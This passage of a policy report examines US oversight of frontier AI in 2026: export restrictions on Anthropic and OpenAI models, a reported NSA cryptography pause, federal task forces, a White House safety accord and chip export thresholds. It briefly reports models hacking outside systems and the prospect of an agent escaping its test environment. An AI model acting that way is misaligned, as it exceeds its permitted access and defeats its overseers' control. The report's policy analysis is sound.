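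The administration rejects the description. A White House official told Axios that GPT-5.6 had received no approval because "no such permission is required or granted", and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited Executive Order 14409 as proof.

The White House order supports the official less than it seems to, because its licensing clause limits only Section 3, and Commerce could still require a licence under export law. The order also only partly supports Conner, since it does not require developers to seek approval.

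Kessler's testimony is harder to reconcile with the official's account. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that developers had learned BIS could restrict a model's spread if they skipped the order's voluntary path. A company that hears this from the head of the export control agency will reasonably treat a request as close to an instruction.

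"Licensing" was literally accurate for Anthropic for 18 days, at least for foreign users, because the letter required a licence. The word fits OpenAI less well, because nobody ordered it to delay. OpenAI might have been able to refuse without consequences, though by Sacks's account Anthropic's refusal of a similar request led to the directive. A normal licensing system also has published criteria, an application and a decision with reasons. Developers got none of these in June, so they faced some of the burdens of licensing without its main protections.

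A later report suggests that the practice continued in secret. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote on 6 December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". If true, this would be strong evidence for Conner. But VandeHei named no models, and it is unclear whether he was counting the June cases.

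Critics on the right reach much the same conclusion as Conner because they dislike regulation. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* says the directive imposes the preclearance that the order disclaimed, with even less process. It adds that export controls work when inspectors can count physical goods at a known site, which they cannot do for a cloud service. It also argues that foreign governments will now see American models as something Washington can switch off. The libertarian Cato Institute objects that the administration failed to follow the rule of law. It also cites the security executive Katie Moussouris, who thought the information Amazon obtained was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

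Defenders of the intervention can point to its speed, since a jailbreak can spread within hours and Commerce could not have written an ordinary rule in time. Sacks argued that Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer product available over safety. Conner himself accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* takes a middle position. It suggests that the action was a disputed safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool, and that it covered all foreigners because export control was the only tool immediately available.

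That reading seems the most plausible for the first weekend. If officials believed that hundreds of millions of people could access a cyber weapon, taking it offline while they checked was defensible. But urgency does not explain why Commerce still had not published its reasons when it lifted the controls, or why it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Hegseth also weakened that reading by citing the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

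Anthropic does not object to the government having this power. Two days before the directive, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for AI research done by AI, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted the government to be able to block models that failed, with protections against political favouritism.

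### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the government reportedly tried to restrict research as well as releases. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed this by the next day (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause but said it was unclear whether all the laboratories had complied.

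VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies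 planned to move their systems to those methods by mid-2027, years ahead of schedule.

The statement did not announce a pause. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that the companies had restricted access to the research. They still defended testing models for such abilities before release, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). There is good evidence that the companies and the government worked together on disclosure, but the only evidence of a request to stop comes from anonymous accounts.

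Officials would struggle to compel such a pause, because research by American staff on a company's own computers involves no export, sale or foreign customer. Export law might keep foreign employees away from some of the work, but it would not stop their colleagues. A pause would also bind only the laboratories that agreed to it, and the companies observed that American labs "are not the only research labs". The case for secrecy, however, is much stronger here than it was for Fable, because a detailed public explanation could show attackers where to look, and replacing vulnerable encryption across the internet will take years.

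### What would make a restriction reviewable

A temporary restriction is reviewable if someone outside the agency can find out what it requires and why, and can have it overturned if the reasons are bad. That takes at least four things.

The government should state the law it relies on and the facts that make the model dangerous. Lutnick cited only the law. If he had also put the facts in writing, Anthropic could have answered on the first day that other models did the same thing, and officials would have had to explain why that did not matter.

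The restriction should expire on a fixed date unless officials renew it with new evidence. Anthropic's restrictions lasted 18 days and OpenAI's 13, so an initial limit of about three weeks would have covered both. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in a temporary "holding" category of the export list, with technical criteria for which models it covers. Listings in that category normally lapse after a year unless the government extends them. A year is a long time in AI, but the criteria would be public and apply to every developer.

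Officials should also disclose the restriction, with sensitive technical details removed. The June letter became public because Bloomberg obtained it. Six days after the directive, members of Congress asked Commerce for an explanation in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They had to rely on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts. Disclosing that a restriction exists is seldom dangerous once a popular model is no longer available. In a case like the cryptography research, officials could brief the congressional intelligence committees and publish the reasons for the restriction later.

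Finally, the developer and its customers need a court that can act quickly. The 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger generally has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made such a challenge in a lawsuit filed on 23 June, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once Anthropic's models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge decided whether access to a model is an export, so Commerce could claim again that it is.

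The table applies these conditions to the three cases.

| Condition | Directive to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | Reported cryptography request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds | Partly: legal provisions but no facts | No: general security concerns, known from press reports | No: known only from anonymous sources |
| Time limit | No: "until further notice" | No: OpenAI expected "weeks" | None reported |
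| Disclosure | Partly: Anthropic announced it, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later | Partly: OpenAI announced the request, but the government published no criteria | No: the joint statement did not mention a request |
| Appeal to a court | Possible, but the controls ended before a ruling | No order to appeal against | No order to appeal against |

Companies would need a fast timetable as well as a right to sue. The supply-chain case took about six months to reach judgment. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) notes that Lin had temporarily blocked the measures much earlier. If a restriction lasts less than three weeks, a court would need to hold a hearing on whether to block it temporarily within days. A judge could examine secret evidence in private. Informal requests would still escape review unless officials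 had to put any request to delay a model in writing and treat it as a formal restriction once the company objected.

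## Coordinating agencies through a task force

At least five federal offices took part in the June 2026 restrictions: BIS, CAISI, the Treasury and two White House offices. In a task force, officials from several agencies share what they know, divide the work and try to settle disagreements before they act.

No single department can do the whole job. The Commerce Department tests AI models and administers export controls, the Defense Department includes the NSA, and the Treasury and Homeland Security know the banks, power grids and hospitals that an AI-assisted attack might hit. The intelligence agencies may be the first to learn that a foreign government has stolen a model.

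Poor coordination has already caused confusion, even within the Commerce Department, which houses both BIS and CAISI. The head of BIS told Congress that CAISI did risk assessments like the one behind the Anthropic directive, but Anthropic says CAISI thought well of the models' safeguards.

Developers face the same confusion. According to NIST, the Commerce secretary has made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and research on commercial AI. But the NSA decides whether a model is covered, and the Pentagon is building the system for reporting incidents. If a company's unreleased model breaks into someone's server, the company might have to explain the incident to all three.

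### Design choices

Whoever sets up a task force has to choose a chair. The head of a technical office understands the models but has no authority over cabinet secretaries. A cabinet member can get decisions made but has little time for detail and tends to see the problem from their own department's perspective.

A larger task force brings in more expertise, but also more officials who can slow a decision. Leaving an agency out is risky too, because its staff may ignore what the task force decides.

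Most task forces can only advise. Congress often gives a power to a particular official, and a task force cannot use it on that official's behalf. A task force with access to the president can still be effective inside the government, because the president can order agencies to follow its recommendations. But it has no more power over companies than its members already had.

A task force needs some staff of its own to check what agencies tell it, because officials on loan still answer to their home agencies and have reason to defend those agencies' positions. Evaluators borrowed for a task force also have less time to test models.

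Task force members need security clearances to see the NSA's benchmark or reports of foreign spying. But if most of the work is classified, the task force will struggle to consult university researchers, small developers or hospitals. It could keep the sensitive evidence in a classified annex and publish the rest.

A short deadline forces officials to decide while the evidence is still current, but it leaves little time to gather more, and the task force may dissolve before anyone carries out its advice.

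Public reporting lets outsiders judge whether a task force has done its job, and it helps companies that were not part of the discussions. The secret framework for model reviews shows the risk of withholding information. On the day of the August briefing, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies without an invitation could face a complicated choice about whether to take part.

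### The TRAINS Taskforce

The AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024. It put into practice part of a national security memorandum on AI that President Biden had recently issued. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the institute as chair and lists the first members:

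- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

The laboratories matter because some tests need evaluators who already know secret information. To judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is dangerous, an evaluator has to know whether the advice is correct, and few people at a standards agency could tell. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories, announced in December that it had joined the task force (PNNL, 2024).

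The task force covered nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members were to develop new tests and benchmarks, assess risks together and hold joint red-teaming exercises. The Treasury was not a founding member, although banks are an obvious target for AI-assisted hacking.

TRAINS outlived the administration that created it. When Commerce turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, the taskforce continued under the new office. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, who regularly give feedback on CAISI's evaluations. It probably survived partly because it requires little of anyone outside the government. The BIS reporting rule, which put duties on companies, did not survive the same change of president.

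The taskforce's output is less clear. NIST updated its announcement in May 2026 to report the larger membership, but the update lists no benchmark, joint assessment or exercise that TRAINS has completed. Some of the taskforce's work is presumably classified. Its experts seem able to fill at least one gap in CAISI's published work by checking whether a model's answers to sensitive biological questions are right.

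Even a very productive TRAINS could not settle policy, because it advises an office that cannot block a release.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the president dealt with the developers' leaders himself, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list, although both build their own models and run data centres that other developers rent.

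The text takes up one page, with a second for signatures. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
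- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

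Publicly traded companies already handle their accounts in much this way, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. But AI auditors have nothing comparable to the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors work from, and the companies they are supposed to check will write the standards.

The reports also go no further than the board. In Mascellino's account, none of the four layers sends anything to the government, so officials would learn of a failed audit only if the company told them or someone leaked it.

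On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A board committee might have stepped in if the warnings had reached it and its members had been willing to overrule the executives. Directors may be less willing to do so where one shareholder can replace them, as Zuckerberg can at Meta.

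Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and said that AI firms should police themselves. In practice, the accord gives no agency new powers and sets no penalty for breaking it. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and the administration's anger. Signatories and officials disagree about how much more is needed. Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

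Some officials think the accord has more legal force than it appears to. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and others argue that outside audits and direct reports to boards have consequences under securities law comparable to those of ordinary regulation. A company selling shares may not mislead investors about anything important. If an auditor told the company's board that its safety controls had failed, and the company kept telling investors they worked, it could face lawsuits and an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

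This is a real incentive, particularly for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. But securities law is designed to protect investors, and a company can often comply by disclosing the danger. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An honest warning like this may protect the company from shareholders' legal claims without making the public safer.

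Within two months of signing the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced wider access for outside assessors. Their arrangements resemble the accord's third layer, though it is unclear how much the accord influenced them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social on Sunday 4 October. Its name comes from an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use, which he had signed on the same day as the accord (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

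The post put American leadership first. According to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), the task force is to coordinate federal work to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect Americans' interests. It will also coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

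Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. The other three leaders are:

- Emil Michael, a vice chair, who is the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law
- Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran and director of the Office of Personnel Management

They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) also lists the defense secretary and Sacks.

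Neither list includes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department houses both CAISI and BIS. The lists may be incomplete, but if Lutnick is not a member, the Force will have to work through others to reach the officials who test models and restrict their export.

Through his job, Clayton sees what foreign governments are doing and gains experience coordinating agencies that guard their independence. But his legal authority covers intelligence, not Commerce or the Treasury. Intelligence officials are also used to working in secret, and the administration has already been reluctant to publish its rules for model reviews.

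The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day window that ends around 12 February 2027. The members agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military uses); and "model control and accountability".

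The Force will also write its own report within the 120 days, covering AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government should be responsible for. The report could widen the government's attention to include biological risks and loss of control, for which the federal programme has had no equivalent of the NSA's cyber benchmark.

Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the White House accord, as Stan reported. It could add some of what the accord lacks, such as a common audit standard or a way for officials to see the results. Michael is building the incident-notification system. Kupor's first task is to consult the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, while the group as a whole keeps in close contact with AI companies.

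By 6 December, the Force was 52 days into its window. Almost all of its publicly known work dates from October, and it does not appear to have issued recommendations since.

The government has also set up a separate AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, with a narrower focus. NAM's *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order* describes a related request in Executive Order 14409, which asks security officials to work with agency heads and technology companies on software flaws found by models such as Mythos. This work depends on engineers and a fast, secure way to warn the people who can fix a flaw, so it makes sense to keep it separate from a committee of cabinet members. The two bodies will still need to share information, because an AI agent may escape its test environment through a flaw that nobody else knows about. Bessent is in a good position to connect them.

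The table sets TRAINS and the Force against the design choices.

| Design choice | TRAINS Taskforce | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | CAISI, a testing office | The director of national intelligence |
| Members | Experts from more than ten agencies | Cabinet members, agency heads and advisers |
| Power | Gives feedback on model evaluations | Advises the president; members keep their own agencies' powers |
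| Staff | Experts drawn from member agencies | All four leaders have other full-time jobs; no separate staff reported |
| Classified material | The NSA and national laboratories take part | The chair oversees the intelligence agencies |
| Deadline | None announced | About 12 February 2027 |
| Public reporting | Founding announcement and brief updates | Statements after the first meeting; a report is due by the deadline |

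### Comparison with the Gladstone plan

The Gladstone plan's task force would have checked that developers complied with mandatory safeguards. The Super Intelligence Force has no mandatory safeguards to oversee and relies on the accord, which companies signed voluntarily, and on the information they choose to give Michael.

The promises also differ in content. The Gladstone safeguards would have become stricter as models became more dangerous. The accord calls on companies to monitor capabilities and fix the problems they find, but Mascellino mentions no level of capability at which a company must add safeguards or stop.

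The two would have differed less in practice if officials had needed the Gladstone plan's fallback of voluntary compliance. A task force overseeing voluntary promises would have been much like the Force, but probably with less access to the president.

The Force also has much less time, with roughly four months compared to the years the Gladstone plan allowed for its interim stage. That is long enough to divide up the work and write recommendations, but too short to see whether companies keep their promises.

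### How the Force could fail

The Force has to reconcile what Curi calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary model reviews. Commerce runs these reviews, which have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and now Google. Sacks and Michael are wary of anything that might slow development, and of rules that might reduce competition among frontier companies.

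A group split in this way may agree only on recommendations too vague to matter. But if the task force had been drawn from one faction, the other could have fought its conclusions from outside. Wiles receives the group's reports, which should help those who want oversight, but Kupor says that Trump has explicitly ordered the group not to let anything hold up innovation.

The factions may also be less fixed than they look. Michael is on the sceptical side, yet he is building the incident system and has threatened uncooperative companies with export controls. This suggests that an official can oppose general rules for AI and still want the government to be told quickly when a model escapes.

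Lack of authority is likely to be a bigger problem with companies than with agencies. If Trump accepts a recommendation, he can tell departments to carry it out that day, but an agency needs a law that covers the subject to bind a developer. The Federal Trade Commission might offer one route, since it can act against companies that deceive the public and has long used that power against firms that break their own privacy promises. Ferguson could try to treat a broken safety promise the same way. The outcome would be uncertain, because a company could reply that the accord was a statement of intent and that no customer relied on it.

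Kupor answers critics who want binding rules by arguing that such rules would be out of date almost at once. He told Curi that the worst course would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and base regulations on it that turned out to have unintended effects. His objection is fair for technical numbers, such as SB 1047's cost cutoff and the compute thresholds in other laws.

The argument is much weaker against duties that contain no such numbers. Requirements to report a serious incident within 72 hours or to hire an independent auditor do not become obsolete when models improve. The accord's four layers are duties of this kind, so Congress could write them into law without guessing what models will be able to do in two years. An agency could then update the technical details, as Winter and Bullock recommend.

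If OpenAI keeps up its recent pace of releases, the evidence may change twice before the Force reports. Its deadline is also ten days before NIST stops taking comments on how to measure biological and other uplift, so the Force may have to give its views on biosecurity before the government has agreed on how to test for such uplift.

Officials have not publicly named a body to take over in February. Kupor suggested that the Force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies. Each agency would regulate the industries it knows, but without a permanent coordinator, this division would bring back the confusion that led to the task force. TRAINS will probably still exist and has the technical experts, but its chair lacks the rank to settle disputes between departments. The Force could reduce the confusion by naming one official to carry out each recommendation and setting a date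 for that official to report back publicly.

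## Deciding which chips need an export licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 suits chips much better than it suits models. Since 2022 BIS has used it to require licences for many exports of the chips that companies use to train and run frontier models. BIS has changed which chips need a licence several times, because strict limits cost American companies sales, while loose limits let foreign rivals buy the computing power the controls are meant to withhold.

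### How a control is built

BIS lists each product it controls under a code. Most AI chips fall under 3A090, and the servers that contain them fall under 4A090. A performance threshold separates these chips from the ordinary ones in phones and laptops.

The next factor is the chip's destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is D:5, which covers more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS treats Macau the same way.

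The buyer can matter more than the destination. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for goods others can buy without one, and it restricts sales to military users. Since 2023 it has also treated a company as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the chip rules by taking delivery in another country.

The last part is the policy for deciding applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant has an unusually good case. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. Changing this policy can matter as much as changing a threshold. In January 2026, the government opened the Chinese market to Nvidia's H200 but kept the chip on the control list. BIS changed only how officials review applications to export it.

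Nvidia has most of its AI chips made in Taiwan, but American law still applies to them. Under the "foreign direct product rule", BIS can control goods that a foreign factory makes using American technology or equipment.

### Measuring a chip's performance

BIS measures speed by total processing performance (TPP). If R is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on, then

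TPP = R × b.

Multiplying by the bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or twice as many on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of about 15,800. If the results differ, BIS uses the highest. It ignores the doubled speeds that sales brochures often list, which a chip reaches only when half the numbers it multiplies are zeros.

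Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. It stops a manufacturer from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. Four quarter-size H100s would each have a TPP of 3,956, below the main limit of 4,800, but their density would still be 19.4, the same as the whole chip's.

The October 2023 rule, which set these limits, created two classes of controlled chip. The stricter class covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower class covers data-centre chips that meet either of these tests:

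- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

The table applies the formulas to four Nvidia chips. The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, and its area is approximate.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
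| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 1,600 | 22.5 | 8,000 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule came out. Its TPP of 2,368 is about 1 percent below 2,400, so it does not meet the first test for the lower class. It meets the TPP part of the second test, but its density of 2.9 is below the required 3.2. The H20 is in effect an H100 with many of its arithmetic units switched off, and the unused silicon still counts towards the area, which lowers the density. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 to China without a licence.

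TPP is a good guide to how fast a chip can train a model, but a poorer one to how fast it can answer questions. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read them at most 57 times per second (4,000 ÷ 70) and an H100 48 times. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but can serve a single user slightly faster. This advantage disappears when a data centre handles many users at once, because each read of the weights then serves all of them and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Even so, the 2023 thresholds left out memory bandwidth, which has become more important as models compute for longer on each question.

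### The 2022 and 2023 rules

The United States has been tightening controls on China's access to advanced chips since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. On 7 October 2022, BIS issued the first broad AI chip rule, which controlled advanced chips, the computers that contain them and certain chipmaking items. The rule also restricted some activities by Americans that would help China's chip industry.

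That rule required a licence for a chip if it both reached what would now be a TPP of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia reduced the connection speed of its two best chips, renamed them the A800 and H800, and kept selling them to China without reducing their computing performance.

A year later, BIS dropped the connection test and added performance density. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the 2023 package as an attempt to close loopholes in the 2022 rules. The package took effect on 17 November 2023, covered the A800 and H800, and extended the licence requirement to many countries outside D:5. Nvidia responded by designing the H20 to comply with the new rules.

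Nvidia acted lawfully both times. A company has to know the limit to obey it, and can then design a chip that falls just below it. BIS can set the limit lower than the level that worries it, but it would then control some chips that would do little harm.

### The AI Diffusion rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Earlier rules had mostly concerned China and countries from which chips might reach it. The new rule would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on which of three tiers a country was in.

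The United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely, while China and other embargoed countries remained shut out. More than 120 other countries, including India, Poland and the Gulf states, would have faced national limits. The basic allowance through 2027 was a combined TPP of 790 million per country, or about 50,000 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,824). Small orders did not count towards it, and approved data-centre companies could exceed it if they met security conditions.

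The rule also created the first American export control on model weights. The control applied to models trained with 10^26 operations or more and exempted any model whose developer had published the weights.

Supporters saw the caps as a way to keep most frontier computing in the United States and allied countries, and to get other countries to accept security standards in exchange for more chips. Industry and several partner governments protested, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. Countries that had done nothing wrong objected to the caps, which gave them a reason to look for other suppliers.

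Companies were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. But the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which left exporters unsure whether parts that repeated older guidance still applied.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the government privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two, which let officials restrict chips that the 2023 thresholds did not cover. They said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for H20 stock it could no longer sell.

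Three months later the administration reversed itself. Nvidia said in July that officials had assured it they would grant the licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to trade talks with China over rare-earth magnets. In August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. Critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the 2018 act forbids charging a fee for a licence.

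The reversal led to few chip sales. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly on the grounds that it might contain a hidden means of control, and Nvidia's H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025 were only about $50 million.

The H20's computing abilities did not change between April and July, so if the chip was too dangerous to sell in the spring, it was still too dangerous after the trade talks. If it was harmless, Nvidia lost billions of dollars unnecessarily. Either way, the Chinese government learned that chip controls were open to negotiation.

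In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by listed firms, since a listed firm could otherwise buy through a subsidiary. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, the administration suspended the change for a year, to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

### Allowing the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD could sell its comparable MI325X, to approved customers in China if the government received a 25 percent share, according to the law firm Pillsbury. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 has 6.7 times its total processing performance (TPP). In January 2026, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States, which gave the government its share without taxing exports.

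BIS put the decision into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule moved licence applications for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, while the B200 exceeds both limits.

The text in the Federal Register (2026) attaches a long list of conditions. The exporter has to show that:

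- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users
- exports of the product to China will not exceed half of what American customers have bought
- the chips are not for military, weapons or intelligence use, including by remote users
- the buyer has adequate physical security and checks its own customers
- an independent American laboratory has tested samples from each shipment

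The 50 percent cap makes it much harder to repeat the H20 strategy, because a chip that Nvidia designed only for China would have no American sales and therefore no export allowance. According to the rule's summary, the new policy also covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. But the cap only weakly limits total exports. If Americans had bought a million H200s since the chip's launch, Nvidia could apply to send 500,000 to China, and AMD would have a separate allowance for the MI325X.

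If a buyer rents out computing power, one licence condition bars it and its customers from passing on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese developer that rented H200s from publishing an open model trained on them. BIS could hardly enforce the condition once the model was published, because it would have to prove which chips the developer had used.

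The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. Shipments from other countries, and sales to Chinese companies' facilities abroad, remain subject to the presumption of denial. This makes sense if officials want each chip to pass through an American laboratory, but it oddly gives a Chinese company a better chance of getting an H200 for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

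### How many H200s China received

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licences to export more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries carry the label "Approved, not shipped". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. If true, that is troubling, because case-by-case review works only if officials spend enough time on each case.

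*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that the United States had licensed a wider group of buyers, but deliveries were still negligible. China was holding back the chips through its own import licences. In August the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had US permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. That condition is hard to reconcile with the January rule, which kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad.

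Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, or 9 percent of the number approved by May. On 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said Nvidia had stopped these shipments and had no plans for more. She did not explain why, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company's chair, Harvey Jones, said only that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

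### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) replaced the AI Diffusion rule on 19 November 2026. It formally removed the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps and the control on model weights. The older licence requirements for China and dozens of other countries came back into force, and the new rule added two more requirements.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers would send the chips on to someone else. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

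The other new requirement concerns foreign data centres that rent out computing power. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to Chinese companies, or to others headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. This threshold equals about 760 H200s or 333 B200s.

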